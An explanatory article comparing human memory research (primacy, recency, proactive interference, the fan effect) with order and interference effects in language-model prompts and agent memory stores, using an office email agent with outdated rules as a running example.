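# Order and interference effects in the memories that LLM agents retrieve and use

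## What human memory research measured, and how an agent's memory differs

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. An LLM agent is a system that uses such a model to carry out tasks with tools, such as searching files, editing documents and sending email. The model retains nothing between sessions, so developers often give the agent a persistent memory, a collection of written records that it adds to as it works and consults later. After some months, the collection holds many records on the same subjects, some of them out of date, and the agent's behaviour depends on which ones it retrieves and follows.

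Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people since the 1890s, and four of their findings recur in research on language models. The primacy effect is better recall of the first items in a sequence, and the recency effect is better recall of the last. Proactive interference occurs when earlier material impairs recall of later material. The fan effect occurs when retrieving facts about a thing becomes slower or less accurate as more facts are associated with it. For agents, primacy and recency also include heavier use of the first or last items, since an agent may act on a record without reciting it.

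A model's errors may resemble human errors, share a cause with them, or matter for safety, and each of these can be true without the others. Two curves of the same shape are enough to show resemblance. Showing a shared cause requires evidence about what happens inside the model, and showing that the errors matter for safety requires a harmful action that the memory caused.

### Position in a list

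In 1962 Bennet Murdock gave lists of words to 103 people in six groups. According to Simply Psychology's *Serial Position Effect (Glanzer & Cunitz, 1966)*, the lists ran from ten words at two seconds a word to forty words at one second a word. After each list the participants recalled as many words as they could in any order, a task called free recall. They remembered words from the beginning (primacy) and the end (recency) better than words from the middle. A plot of accuracy against an item's place in the list, called a serial position curve, is U-shaped when both effects occur.

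Four years later, Murray Glanzer and Anita Cunitz tested whether the two ends of the curve had separate causes. In one experiment, described in Themantic Education's *Key Study* (2018), 46 enlisted army men saw one-syllable words on a screen while an experimenter read them out. The men wrote down the words they remembered either immediately or after 10 or 30 seconds. A delay filled with another task removed the recency effect but not the primacy effect. Glanzer and Cunitz concluded that the last words came from a short-term store that soon empties, and the first words from a long-term store. A 1971 follow-up, *The Primacy Effect in Short Term Memory*, supported this conclusion. It found that delay changed only the recency end of the curve, while list length and how meaningful the words were changed the primacy end.

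The first words on a list may reach the long-term store more often because people rehearse them more. In *Rehearsal Processes in Free Recall*, Rundus and Atkinson (1969) asked people to rehearse aloud as they studied and recorded what they said. Early words received the most rehearsal, and the more a word was rehearsed, the more likely people were to recall it. People also recalled the words they were repeating just before the test well. Better recall of both early and late words may therefore come from what people do while they study. A language model does not repeatedly rehearse the opening of its prompt while processing the rest, so if it favours the opening, the cause is probably different.

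Some results from people also challenge the two-store explanation. Poltrock and MacLeod (1977), in *Primacy and Recency in the Continuous Distractor Paradigm*, placed 15 seconds of distracting activity before and after every word in a ten-word list. The two-store explanation predicts that the filled delay after the last word will erase its advantage, yet recency can reappear under this procedure. The U-shaped curve in free recall is well established, but its cause is less settled, which is a reason to be careful about inferring a cause from a similar curve in a machine.

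### Earlier learning against later learning

John Bergström published the first experiments on interference in 1893, according to MacLeod's *Interference theory*, a history of the field. People sorted a deck of 80 cards, each showing one of ten words or pictures, into piles. They then sorted the reshuffled deck with the piles in new places. The second sort took considerably longer, and people kept reaching for the old locations. The slowdown almost vanished when the second deck had different words or pictures, so tiredness could not explain it.

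Later experimenters mostly used pairs of words. A person first learns a list of A-B pairs, such as "table–river", and then a list of A-C pairs, such as "table–candle", which keep the first words but change the second. Testing recall of C measures proactive interference from B, while testing recall of B measures retroactive interference, the harm that later material does to the recall of earlier material. The design is a reasonable small-scale model of a fact that changes over time, since the same question has successive answers.

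In 1957, Benton Underwood made proactive interference central to the study of forgetting by comparing existing studies in which people had learned a list and taken a test 24 hours later. Some experimenters reported that students forgot about 20% of the list and others nearly 80%, as Wixted (2004) explains in *The Psychology and Neuroscience of Forgetting*. Underwood ordered the studies by how many lists the students had already learned in the laboratory, and that number accounted for nearly all of the variation. Students who had learned more earlier lists forgot more of the last one.

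Underwood's result covers only studies in which people learned the earlier lists in one concentrated block. When he and Bruce Ekstrand later spread the earlier learning over four days, they observed no proactive interference. Wixted takes this as one reason to doubt that proactive interference causes much everyday forgetting. An agent's records also accumulate over days and months, but there is little reason to expect the same protection, because an unedited record enters the prompt in its original wording, however old it is.

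The balance between the two kinds of interference also depends on the delay before the test. In 1948 Underwood had people learn an A-B list and an A-C list in quick succession. MacLeod reports that they recalled more of the second list after five hours, but recalled the two lists equally well after two days, because they had forgotten part of the second list and none of the first. Wixted likewise writes that proactive interference is minimal shortly after people learn the second list and grows with time. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) compares its results for language models with a human pattern in which new learning harms old learning more than the reverse. Any statement of that pattern should specify the delay. A model that answers as soon as it has processed its prompt has no obvious counterpart to these delays.

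### Many memories behind one cue

Interference can build up within minutes. In a standard short-term memory test, a person reads three consonants, counts backwards to prevent rehearsal, and then tries to recall them. In 1962, Geoffrey Keppel and Underwood looked at the first three trials separately. As the counting went on longer, recall levelled off at 99% on the first trial but at 58% by the third. Delos Wickens and colleagues later showed that changing the material improves recall again. In the usual version of their test, people get three trials of words from one category, such as fruit, and recall gets worse with each. Those who switch to animals on the fourth trial do much better than those who get fruit again.

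The psychologists Gardiner, Craik and Birtwistle found in 1972 that the recovery does not require a change at the time of study. Their participants studied outdoor games for three trials and indoor games on the fourth, a shift too slight to bring recovery by itself. Recall recovered when the experimenters pointed out the shift, even if they did so only after participants had studied the words. The words must therefore have been in memory, and participants had trouble retrieving them without the hint.

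Olga and Michael Watkins explained this difficulty in general terms in 1975. Malmberg, Criss and colleagues (2012) report that Watkins and Watkins attributed the decline in recall over successive trials of such tests to growing proactive interference. They proposed that this happens through cue overload, in which a cue becomes less useful as more memories share it. "Fruit" is a much better cue when it applies to three words than when it applies to twelve, and switching to "animal" helps because few memories share that cue.

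John Anderson studied the same competition with single facts in a 1974 experiment. *Retrieval of Information from Long-Term Memory* (Anderson, 1983) restates the design. People memorised 26 sentences of the form "A lawyer is in the park". The number of sentences in which a person or place appeared, which ranged from one to three, is called its fan. Participants drilled until they could name all the places paired with each person and all the people paired with each place. They then saw sentences one at a time and pressed a key to indicate whether they had studied each one. The false sentences, or foils, paired the studied people and places in new combinations, so participants could not answer correctly just by recognising the words.

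Participants recognised true sentences in 1.17 seconds on average when the place had a fan of one, and in 1.25 seconds when it had a fan of three. When both person and place had a fan of three, the average was 1.36 seconds. Times for foils also rose with the fan of the place, from 1.23 to 1.40 seconds. Anderson explained this by proposing that each concept has a limited amount of activation to send out, so each path gets less when there are more paths. He later built this idea into the memory equation of ACT-R, a computer model of human thought.

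How quickly people recognise a fact about a concept depends on that fact's share of the practice, not just on how many facts they learned about the concept. Anderson found that people recognised a fact that took up half of the practice on a two-fact concept about as fast as one that took up half of the practice on a four-fact concept. An agent's store can have a similar imbalance when it holds ten copies of an old instruction and one copy of its replacement. Learning new facts can also slow people's recognition of facts they already know well. After Clayton Lewis and Anderson taught people invented statements about famous figures, such as that Napoleon was a singer, people took longer to confirm true facts about those figures.

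### Recall, recognition and response time

These experiments measured memory in different ways. Murdock, Underwood, and Glanzer and Cunitz measured recall, in which a person produces the answer. Anderson tested recognition, in which a person judges whether they have met an item before, and measured how long the judgment took. His participants made few errors, and most of those came from rushing.

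Whether an effect appears can depend on the measure used. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) note in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models through the Lens of Cognitive Psychology* that the serial position curve is usually flatter in recognition than in recall. MacLeod reports that Leo Postman and Keppel found a build-up of proactive interference only when they tested recall. In 1914, Rosa Heine found retroactive interference in recall but never in recognition, though a 1947 study did find it in recognition. An effect can also appear in speed but not in final accuracy. In an experiment that Cao and colleagues cite, a higher fan made accuracy climb more slowly as people had more time to respond, but accuracy eventually reached the same level.

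Most tests of language models measure accuracy but not response time. A drop in a model's accuracy as fan increases is therefore a different finding from the fraction-of-a-second delay that Anderson measured in people, even if both are called the fan effect.

### Three places for a fact

An LLM processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its prompt is the text it receives for one answer, and its context window is the largest number of tokens it can handle at once. An agent's prompt usually contains standing instructions, the conversation so far and any records fetched from memory.

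Facts the model learned in training, such as that an auditor inspects accounts, exist only as a pattern spread across its weights. The weights are billions of numbers, and changing them would take further training. Facts in the prompt are present word for word and are gone when the session ends unless something saves them. Facts in the memory store are on disk, outside the model, and have no influence until a search brings them into a prompt.

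Interference can occur in what a model learned in training, in its prompt, and in its store of records, and researchers study each separately. In catastrophic forgetting, new training damages what a model learned before. Chattaraj and Raj set that problem aside to study competition among items within one prompt. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents*, study competition among records in a store. They cite Underwood as well as Watkins and Watkins, and call the agent's problem functionally analogous to the human one, but do not assume that people and agents share internal mechanisms.

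Attention is the operation within the prompt that most resembles remembering. As the model processes each token, it compares that token with earlier ones and mixes in information from them, giving more weight to better matches. Text in the prompt doesn't fade, so a sentence near the top is as intact as one at the bottom, and any advantage one has over the other comes from the weight it receives.

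### From storage to action

Take an office assistant, an agent that handles a company's email. Over one year the company changed its rule on customer files three times, and the agent's memory store holds all four versions:

- January: send customer files only to the sales team.
- March: send customer files only to the marketing team.
- June: send customer files only to the outside auditor.
- September: send customer files only to the legal team.

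The September version is the current value and the other three are outdated. Each version names a different recipient, so the address on an outgoing email shows which version the agent followed. In October an employee asks the agent to forward a customer file "to whoever should have it". Six steps lead from the September announcement to the email forwarding that file.

1. **Write.** The agent, or a separate program, turns the announcement into a record. It may copy the text whole or shorten it to "customer files: legal team". If the date drops out here, no later step can restore it from the record.
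2. **Store.** The record goes into a database. Some systems delete the version it replaces. This one keeps everything.
3. **Search.** The system turns the October request into a query and scores the stored records against it. Lexical retrieval scores a record by the words it shares with the query. Dense retrieval first converts each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in the main system that Ding and colleagues tested), so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then ranks the records by the closeness of those numbers.
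4. **Place in the prompt.** The best-scoring records go into the prompt in some order. Ding and colleagues let in the top three. Under that limit, at least one version of the customer-file rule has to stay out, and it could be September's.
5. **Read.** The model processes the prompt, and attention gives more weight to some records than to others.
6. **Act.** The model produces an answer or calls a tool, which here sends the file.

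An agent's retrieval stage selects which stored memories enter the prompt. In the use stage, some of the text in the prompt determines the model's answer or action. Psychologists use "retrieval" for the whole act of getting something out of memory, so a human finding about retrieval could correspond to either stage.

If the file goes to the auditor, the September rule may never have reached the prompt, or it may have been there while the model followed June's. Ding and colleagues found failures of both kinds. The email looks the same either way, but the two failures need different repairs. Better search can bring a missing record into the prompt, but it doesn't help when the right record is already there and the model follows another.

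### What each effect predicts about the rule

Carried over to the office assistant, the human effects lead to different expectations about where the file goes.

| Effect | Situation | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Primacy | One version comes first among the records in the prompt | The agent follows that version more often; with records in date order, the file goes to sales |
| Recency | One version comes last among the records in the prompt | The agent follows that version more often; with records in date order, the file goes to legal |
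| Proactive interference | Outdated versions accompany the September rule | More files go to sales, marketing or the auditor as outdated versions accumulate |
| Retroactive interference | Someone asks which rule applied in January | The agent answers with a later version |
| Cue overload | The words "customer files" match all four records | The search has trouble singling out the September rule and may leave it out |
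| Fan effect | Four recipients share a tie to "customer files" | The agent becomes less reliable when someone asks whether a given team may receive them |

Only primacy and recency predict a particular version, based on its position in the prompt. Proactive interference predicts that errors will come from outdated versions, but not which ones. Cue overload and the fan effect predict more difficulty as versions accumulate, but not the file's final state.

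In Murdock's lists the first word was also the oldest, so the effects of position and age could not be separated. An agent's search may return records out of date order, with the September rule first and the January rule last. If the agent then follows the January rule and sends a file to the sales team, the mistake fits a recency effect. If the records were in date order, the same mistake would fit a primacy effect. It is compatible with proactive interference in both cases. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator needs the order of the records in the prompt as well as their dates.

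## How to test a model for primacy and recency, and what the tests show

An investigator who puts the records into the prompt by hand, with no search step, can choose their order and so separate a record's position from its age. This tests only the use stage, and does not cover the order in which a search engine would have returned the records.

### Moving one fact through the prompt

The content of the prompt stays the same while one fact, the target, moves from the first position to the last. The model answers the same question about the target each time. Accuracy at each position, averaged over many lists, gives the serial position curve.

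The best-known test of this kind is *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). It gave several models real questions from Google users, each with 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. Accuracy was often highest when that passage came first or last, a U-shaped curve now known as "lost in the middle". For OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, accuracy could drop by more than 20% as the passage moved. The model answered 56.1% of the questions correctly with no passages, and did worse than that when the answer was in the worst positions among 20 or 30 passages.

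Some facts are easier to recall than others, so a fair test has to shuffle them. Janik (2023), in *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, gave the open model GPT-J lists of up to 20 facts such as "Paul has a guitar", followed by filler text and the start of a sentence about one of the people. An answer counted as correct if the model gave the right noun a higher probability than any other noun. Janik reshuffled the names and objects between lists and tested each position 150 times, so that no memorable object could favour one position. The curve of recall against list position was U-shaped for possessions, occupations and home towns. Recall of the first two or three facts hardly changed as the lists grew longer.

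The office assistant's four rules on customer files conflict, so the test needs a further control. The four records can be arranged in 24 orders, and the September rule appears in each position in six of them. The model may also prefer the word "legal" wherever it appears. Rotating the four teams through the four dates cancels out this preference, because each team is then the current recipient equally often. The full test takes 96 prompts, since each of the four rotations is run in all 24 orders.

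Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, used a small version of this design on Gemma 4-e4b, a Google model. Each prompt held two documents that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", two styles of project management. Fitch swapped the order of the documents and also swapped which word the newer document recommended, which gives four prompts for each pair of words. Let *e* be the logarithm of the odds that the model answers "Waterfall" rather than "Agile". If "Waterfall" stands in the second document in prompts 1 and 4, and in the first document in prompts 2 and 3, then

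position effect = (*e*₁ + *e*₄ − *e*₂ − *e*₃) / 4

A constant preference for "Waterfall" adds the same amount to all four terms, so it cancels out. A negative result means that a word does better when it is in the first document, which is a primacy effect.

The result was negative in all ten wordings of the prompt that Fitch tried, but its size varied about fivefold. In terms of odds, moving a word from the second document to the first multiplied its chances by about 1.4 in one wording and by 5.9 in another. The effect was larger when the two documents were identical except for the recommended word, as the office assistant's rules are. A label such as "official guideline" or "team update" outweighed position by about four to one when the two competed. A single figure for a model's primacy effect means little unless the prompt wording is also reported.

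### How a test can hide or create a curve

Accuracy can vary with position only if the model makes errors. A model that answers correctly at every position has a flat curve, whether or not it treats all positions alike. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. People could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while every model repeated 20 without a mistake. The models also had nearly perfect scores on the other tasks. People's curves also flatten as their scores rise, as *Rapid Prototyping of Event-Driven Contextual Memory in the ACT-Up Cognitive Architecture* (2026) reports for people who saw the same list several times.

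Harder lists can keep a model from getting every answer right, but they don't always work. In *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models*, Morita (2025) trained small networks to judge whether a number had appeared in a list of up to 256. The transformer, the type of network behind most LLMs, still reached perfect accuracy, so Morita had to leave it out of the comparison. Another option is to use a measure that can change while the answers stay correct, such as Fitch's odds or where in the list a model starts its recall.

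In the 12-word recognition test by Cao and colleagues, GPT-4.1 and two smaller open models, from the Mistral and Llama families, recognised every studied word. People given similar lists recall the words at both ends better than those in positions four to eight. These results are hard to compare because the human figures come from recall and the models' figures from recognition, where even people's curves are flatter. Because the models made no errors, the test cannot show whether a longer list or a recall task would reveal a position effect in them.

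A recognition test must also include words that were not on the list, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by answering "yes" every time. In a companion test that Cao and colleagues ran on similar material, GPT-4.1 accepted only 5.3% of unstudied words, so its perfect score on studied words probably did not come from answering "yes" to everything.

Guessing can also create a curve even when memory doesn't differ by position. If a model has lost track of which fact answers the question and always names the last one it read, it will be right whenever the target comes last and wrong otherwise. The investigator can detect this by recording which positions the wrong answers come from. In an agent, this habit is still a recency effect in the sense that the last record is used more, since the customer file goes to the last team named, but it is not evidence that the model retains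 that record better.

The effect of question order can be mistaken for the effect of fact order. In their fan experiment, Cao and colleagues presented the studied facts in random order, then asked a long series of questions within one prompt. Accuracy fell from 91.4% on the earliest questions to 67.1% on the latest because the model accepted false facts more often as earlier questions filled the prompt. It continued to recognise the studied facts. Asking each question in a fresh prompt avoids this confusion.

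Other tests measure how order affects a model's judgment. In 1946 the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people form a better impression of someone when the favourable adjectives come first. Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, adapted the experiment with 200 pairs of job candidates, each pair described by the same six adjectives in different orders. Asked to choose one, GPT-4o picked the candidate whose good qualities were listed first in 65.5% of cases and the other in 31%. When the model rated each candidate separately, most pairs tied and the effect reversed, with the candidate whose bad qualities were listed first winning more often (23% against 9.5%). Six adjectives are easy to recall, so these figures reflect how much weight the model gives each one.

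### How the curve changes with the model and the prompt

Janik also tested Pythia, a family of open models of many sizes. Every size showed a primacy effect, but only some showed a recency effect, and the smallest was not one of them. An earlier release of the same family, trained with different settings, showed recency more regularly. In GPT-J, the recency effect disappeared when ten more facts about the same people came between the list and the question.

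The balance is different in people, whose recency effect is often larger than their primacy effect. In one experiment in *The Interference Gap* (2026), which compares human memory with search systems, people remembered 78.3% of items in position 1, 52.1% in position 10 and 84.7% in position 20. Glanzer and Cunitz found that people lose the recency effect after a delay filled with another task, much as GPT-J loses it after distracting facts, but the dependence on a model's training settings has no human parallel.

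Primacy and recency also depend on how full the context window is. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) tested six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. They placed a short relevant text first, in the middle or last, and added irrelevant text until the prompt filled between 6% and 100% of the window. They measured primacy as accuracy in the first position minus accuracy in the middle, and recency as accuracy in the last position minus accuracy in the middle.

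The curve was U-shaped when the prompt filled up to about half of the context window. In longer prompts, accuracy for the first position fell to or below that of the middle, while accuracy for the last position held up. When the window was full, models tended to do better the closer the relevant text was to the end. Veseli and colleagues suggest that this explains a conflict in earlier work, where tests with short prompts found a dip in the middle and a test with about 100,000 tokens did not. An agent whose prompt grows during a long task could therefore lose its primacy effect partway through, even if the model and the records stay the same.

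Veseli and colleagues also asked two questions about each text, one about a fact it stated and one that required combining several facts. Qwen-2.5-32B answered 82% of the combining questions correctly when it had got the matching stated fact right, and 38% when it had not. When models got the stated fact right, their accuracy on the combining questions depended much less on position, and for some models it barely changed. Most of the position effect therefore seems to come from finding the fact in the prompt, before any reasoning with it. Veseli and colleagues call this step retrieval, but in an agent it belongs to the use stage.

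Some newer models show no dip in accuracy on simple lookups. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered factual questions accurately at every position, even close to its input limit, according to Google's *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) also found no dip in prompts that filled up to 97.5% of Claude's context window. Each of its questions named a drug, a target and a laboratory test, and only one fact matched all three. Because these lookups were easy enough for the models to score high at every position, the results do not rule out a position effect on harder material.

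Harder material still produces a dip in accuracy in the middle. *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual long-document benchmark, tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found that accuracy was lowest in the middle of the document for tasks about single words and whole paragraphs. But most models did best in the middle when restoring a missing sentence. The paper attributes that peak to overlapping words and simple connecting phrases, not to better understanding of the middle. So a model may have different curves for different tasks, and a good score on lookups is weak evidence of how an agent will treat four near-identical rules.

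### Why a transformer may favour both ends

One proposed cause of primacy is causal masking, which lets each token take in information only from itself and earlier tokens. The first token is therefore visible to all the others, while the last is visible only to itself. This advantage for early tokens builds up over the transformer's many attention layers.

A three-token prompt is enough to show this. Assume that attention gives equal weight to every token it can reach. After one layer, token 1 contains only itself, token 2 is half token 1 and half itself, and token 3 is an equal mixture of all three. In the next layer, token 3 averages these three mixtures, so token 1 makes up one third of (1 + 1/2 + 1/3), or 61%, of token 3.

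The end of the prompt also has an advantage, because transformers add each layer's input back to its output. This shortcut, called a residual connection, preserves a direct copy of the last token. The final row of the table assumes that this copy makes up half of the result at each layer.

| Content of the final token | From token 1 | From token 2 | From token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one layer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
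| After two layers | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| After two layers with residual connections | 32% | 24% | 44% |

The model predicts the next word from the final token, so these shares are a rough guide to how much each position can influence the answer. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, worked out the general case and found that influence across positions is U-shaped before any training. In this calculation, the middle's influence shrinks extremely fast as the number of layers grows.

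A trained model does not weight all tokens equally, and it also receives information about their order. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) found that common ways of encoding distance favour nearby tokens and partly offset the bias towards the beginning. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) combined masking, residual connections and position encoding in one calculation, then compared its predictions with the measured influence of input tokens in 30 combinations of model and dataset. The average mismatch was about 85% smaller than with two simpler calculations. This is good evidence that a transformer's design makes it tend to favour certain positions. However, the comparison measured the influence of tokens rather than the model's accuracy, and training can strengthen or weaken the tendency.

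When the question comes only after a list of random keys and values, a model has to process the whole list before it reaches the key in the question. Liu and colleagues put the question before the list as well, and models then looked up the values almost perfectly, which fits the masking account. The same change made little difference with the Wikipedia passages, so masking is not the whole explanation.

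### What training adds

In a later paper with the same main title, *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) found that changing the training changed the curve. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a version of Llama from random starting weights on lists of 64 nouns. One task, free recall, required the whole list in any order. Another, running span, required only the last one to seven items.

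Models trained on free recall recalled nearly every item and started at the beginning of the list. Training on running span produced a recency effect. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks together had a U-shaped accuracy curve. Llama still recalled almost every item after the combined training, but it now started at either end of the list, a change not visible in accuracy alone.

The recency effect follows from a task that rewards recall of recent items. The primacy effect is harder to explain, because free recall rewards every position equally. Salvatore and colleagues trained two other kinds of network on free recall to investigate it. A recurrent network, which reads one item at a time and updates a running summary, showed strong primacy. T5, whose encoder processes each item using both earlier and later ones, had a flat recall curve and was about equally likely to start recall at any position.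 They concluded that primacy needs both a task that demands recall of the whole list and a network that processes the list in one direction.

One-way processing makes primacy more likely but does not guarantee it, and two-way processing does not always prevent position effects. Morita trained an LSTM, another recurrent network that reads in one direction, and its accuracy was uniform across positions. The task was recognition instead of free recall, which may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues found that models with a two-way reader resisted position effects only in prompts no longer than those they had trained on, and that the U-shape returned in longer prompts.

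Salvatore and colleagues also tested attention sinks, a pattern in which the opening tokens draw a large share of attention even when they carry little meaning. When they disrupted the attention layers with the strongest sinks, free recall accuracy fell most for the first item, and the GPT-2 models with combined training lost their U-shaped curve. Performance on running span did not change significantly. Disrupting attention to other positions caused only local damage. This is causal evidence that the sinks support primacy in these small models. But the intervention affected whole layers and lowered recall across the list, so the sinks seem to help with more than the first few items.

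Janik suggests a different explanation, based on training. People may arrange their writing to suit human memory, so that a model trained on their text picks up the same pattern. The difference between the two releases of Pythia suggests that architecture alone does not determine the curve's shape. But Salvatore and colleagues produced the whole U-shape from lists of random nouns, and later from random symbols, so it does not require human storytelling. Further training can also weaken the dip in the middle. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) found that the model Hunyuan-A13B was weakest on facts 30% to 80% of the way through a long prompt, and that this weakness shrank as the model trained on more long texts.

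### Primacy and recency without attention

If the U-shaped curve requires attention, Mamba, a language model without attention, should not show it. Mamba keeps a state of fixed size. At each token, it multiplies the old contents by a factor below 1 and adds the new token. With a factor of 0.9, an item keeps 35% of its strength after ten steps and almost nothing after a hundred. This fading favours recent items and would seem to rule out a primacy effect.

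In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) found both effects in two Mamba models, which do not use attention. They gave the models lists of 8 to 128 statements such as "Mike likes Sara" and tested each position with 50 lists. Recall was better at the start and end of the list than in the middle, and the dip was deeper when every statement used the same verb. Attention is therefore not necessary for either effect.

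The primacy effect came from a small part of the state that hardly fades. Airlangga and colleagues identified the channels that kept early information longest and blocked the first statement from passing through them. Recall of that statement fell sharply, while blocking the same number of random channels made little difference. The state also starts empty, which may help the model recall the first items. When the researchers first filled one layer's state with random values, recall of the middle items improved and the recall curve flattened.

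Mamba learned from ordinary text, so these results do not rule out Janik's explanation. Morita's experiment is a better test of it because the networks received only random numbers. S4, an older relative of Mamba, remembered the earliest numbers best and showed no recency effect, so a primacy effect can arise without attention or training on human writing. Since the two effects can occur separately, a U-shaped curve is not evidence of a single cause.

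### Where the resemblance to people ends

The primacy effect in models produces a recall curve like the human one, but the causes differ. None of these networks rehearses early items as people do. Transformers favor early tokens because of causal masking and attention sinks, while Mamba retains them in channels that decay slowly.

Mamba's recency effect comes closer to the two-store account of human memory, because recent items have had less time to fade. Inserting random words before the question weakened the effect, but it also lowered accuracy at every other position, which the filled delay in Glanzer and Cunitz's experiment did not do. The two-store account is also in doubt. A transformer's prompt does not fade, so its recency effect needs another explanation.

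Salvatore and colleagues propose a more general cause that people and models share. Both may have adapted to the fact that recent information is often the most useful. They cite findings that human forgetting follows the rate at which past items recur in news articles, emails and social media posts. Their own experiments show that changing the demands of training changes a model's curve. The proposal explains why a recency effect is useful but doesn't explain how a brain or a network produces it. The experiments used small models and artificial lists, so they show that training demands can produce a U-shaped curve, but not that those demands produced the curves in commercial assistants.

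## Whether order matters once a search engine chooses the text

A working agent's prompt contains whatever its search returns, so a record stored last can appear first in the prompt. Suppose the office assistant stored the September rule after all the others, at the end of a long meeting record. The search ranks that record second, but the system puts it at the top of the prompt. If the agent then follows the September rule, the result could be called "primacy" because of the record's place in the prompt, or "recency" because of when the rule was stored or where it appears in the record.

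### Four kinds of order

An investigator can vary each order separately.

| Order | What to change | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent stored the record | The sequence in which records enter the store | Their wording, the dates written in them and the query |
| Where the fact sits inside a document | The position of the passage that holds the fact | The wording of that passage and of the rest of the document |
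| The rank the search gives the record | The search method or its scoring weights | The store, and the rule for ordering records in the prompt |
| The record's place in the prompt | The order of the selected records | Which records the search selected |

A record's search rank normally determines both whether it enters the prompt and where it appears there. *In Defense of RAG in the Era of Long-Context Language Models* (2024) selected passages by similarity but then put them back in their original document order. With this ordering, rank affects only which records are included, unless the system also prints the search scores beside them, as the navigation agent in *RAVEN* (2026) does.

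Storage order can matter a great deal even when the model has no preference for old or new records. *RoutePrism* (2026) loaded the same past sessions into an agent's memory forwards and backwards, leaving their dates and contents unchanged. When the memory kept only the eight sessions loaded last, the model Luna answered 20.6% of questions correctly after forward loading and 8.1% after backward loading. The difference came from deletion before the model read anything, as the two orders left entirely different sessions in the store. For 24 questions, changing the order removed the session needed to answer them, and Luna was always right with that session and always wrong without it. Putting the session back restored every correct answer, while adding a comparable session instead restored only one.

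### Why the best positions may not help

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means answering questions with text that a search engine fetches. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) tested whether position effects still matter in such systems. The researchers took questions from three public benchmarks and searched Wikipedia with BM25, a standard method that matches words, and BGE, which compares text embeddings. They ran each method with and without a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the top results.

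They also measured how misleading each irrelevant passage was. They told a model to answer a question from one passage alone, or to decline if the passage did not contain the answer. The passage's distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

distracting effect = 1 − P(the model declines)

They called an irrelevant passage a hard distractor if it scored above 0.8. The June rule would probably be a hard distractor for a question about where customer files go now, because it is on topic and gives a definite but wrong answer.

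The ten highest-ranked passages included at least one hard distractor for 50.5% of questions with BM25 alone, 62.8% with BGE, and 65.5% with BGE and a reranker. The search methods that found more relevant passages also returned more misleading ones.

In a controlled test, Cuconasu and colleagues placed one relevant passage at different positions in a list with four barely distracting ones. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 82.7% of questions correctly when the relevant passage came last, 80.8% when it came first and 79.0% when it came second, its worst position. The largest gap in such tests was about five points. Hard distractors also had more influence at the ends of the list, with a distracting effect of 36–44%, compared with 28–34% in the middle.

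The researchers then took the top five passages from a real search and arranged them in five ways. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with BGE and a reranker.

| Arrangement | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rank first | 68.5 | 74.3 |
| Highest rank last | 71.3 | 74.4 |
| Random | 71.0 | 74.6 |
| Highest ranks where relevant passages help most | 71.7 | 74.3 |
| Highest ranks where distractors harm least | 70.8 | 75.5 |

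None of these arrangements differed significantly from random order. Across all the models, search methods and list lengths, the study made 56 such comparisons and found one significant difference, fewer than expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold. But it tested each arrangement only against random order, so it did not test the 3.2-point gap between Qwen's best arrangement and plain rank order for significance.

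Cuconasu and colleagues argue that the effect of order is small because a good position helps relevant and misleading passages alike. In their controlled tests, Qwen scored 76.7% with the relevant passage in fifth place and a hard distractor in third, and 71.6% with the two swapped. Someone who knew which passage was relevant could therefore gain about five points by arranging them. But a search engine tends to rank both highly. If either is equally likely to get the higher rank, putting the higher-ranked one fifth and the other third gives 76.7% half the time and 71.6% the other half, an average of 74.2%. Reversing the arrangement gives the same average. Real search engines rank the relevant passage higher more than half the time, so a small advantage may remain.

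The effect was small for other reasons too. If the search finds no relevant passage, reordering the results cannot help, and if it finds several, one of them will often be in a good position anyway. The models could also answer many of the questions from training alone. Llama 3.3 70B answered 92.2% of the questions in one benchmark without any passages. An agent cannot learn its company's rule on customer files from training, so position may matter more for private records than it did in these tests.

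Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. If a new order corrects ten answers and makes ten others wrong, the average stays the same, but the office assistant now sends ten files to the wrong team that it previously sent to the right one. In *Stable-RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reordered the same five passages and found that models' answers often changed, even when the passage with the answer stayed first. In that case, they report that reordering produced wrong answers at a rate of 50.8% for Llama-3-8B, but their definition doesn't make clear whether this is a share of questions or of orderings. In a clearer comparison, they shuffled the search results for six existing methods meant to make the same model more reliable, and accuracy fell for all six, by 0.6 to 5.7 points.

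### When passages belong in sequence

Cuconasu and colleagues used factual questions that a single passage can answer. Order matters more when the passages are pieces of one story. In *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025) gave GPT-4o about 30,000 tokens of passages from long documents. It answered 93.1% of multiple-choice questions correctly when the passages were in document order, and 87.8% when the passages most similar to the question came first. *MemoryCard* (2026) likewise found that time order generally worked better than rank or random order for questions about long videos.

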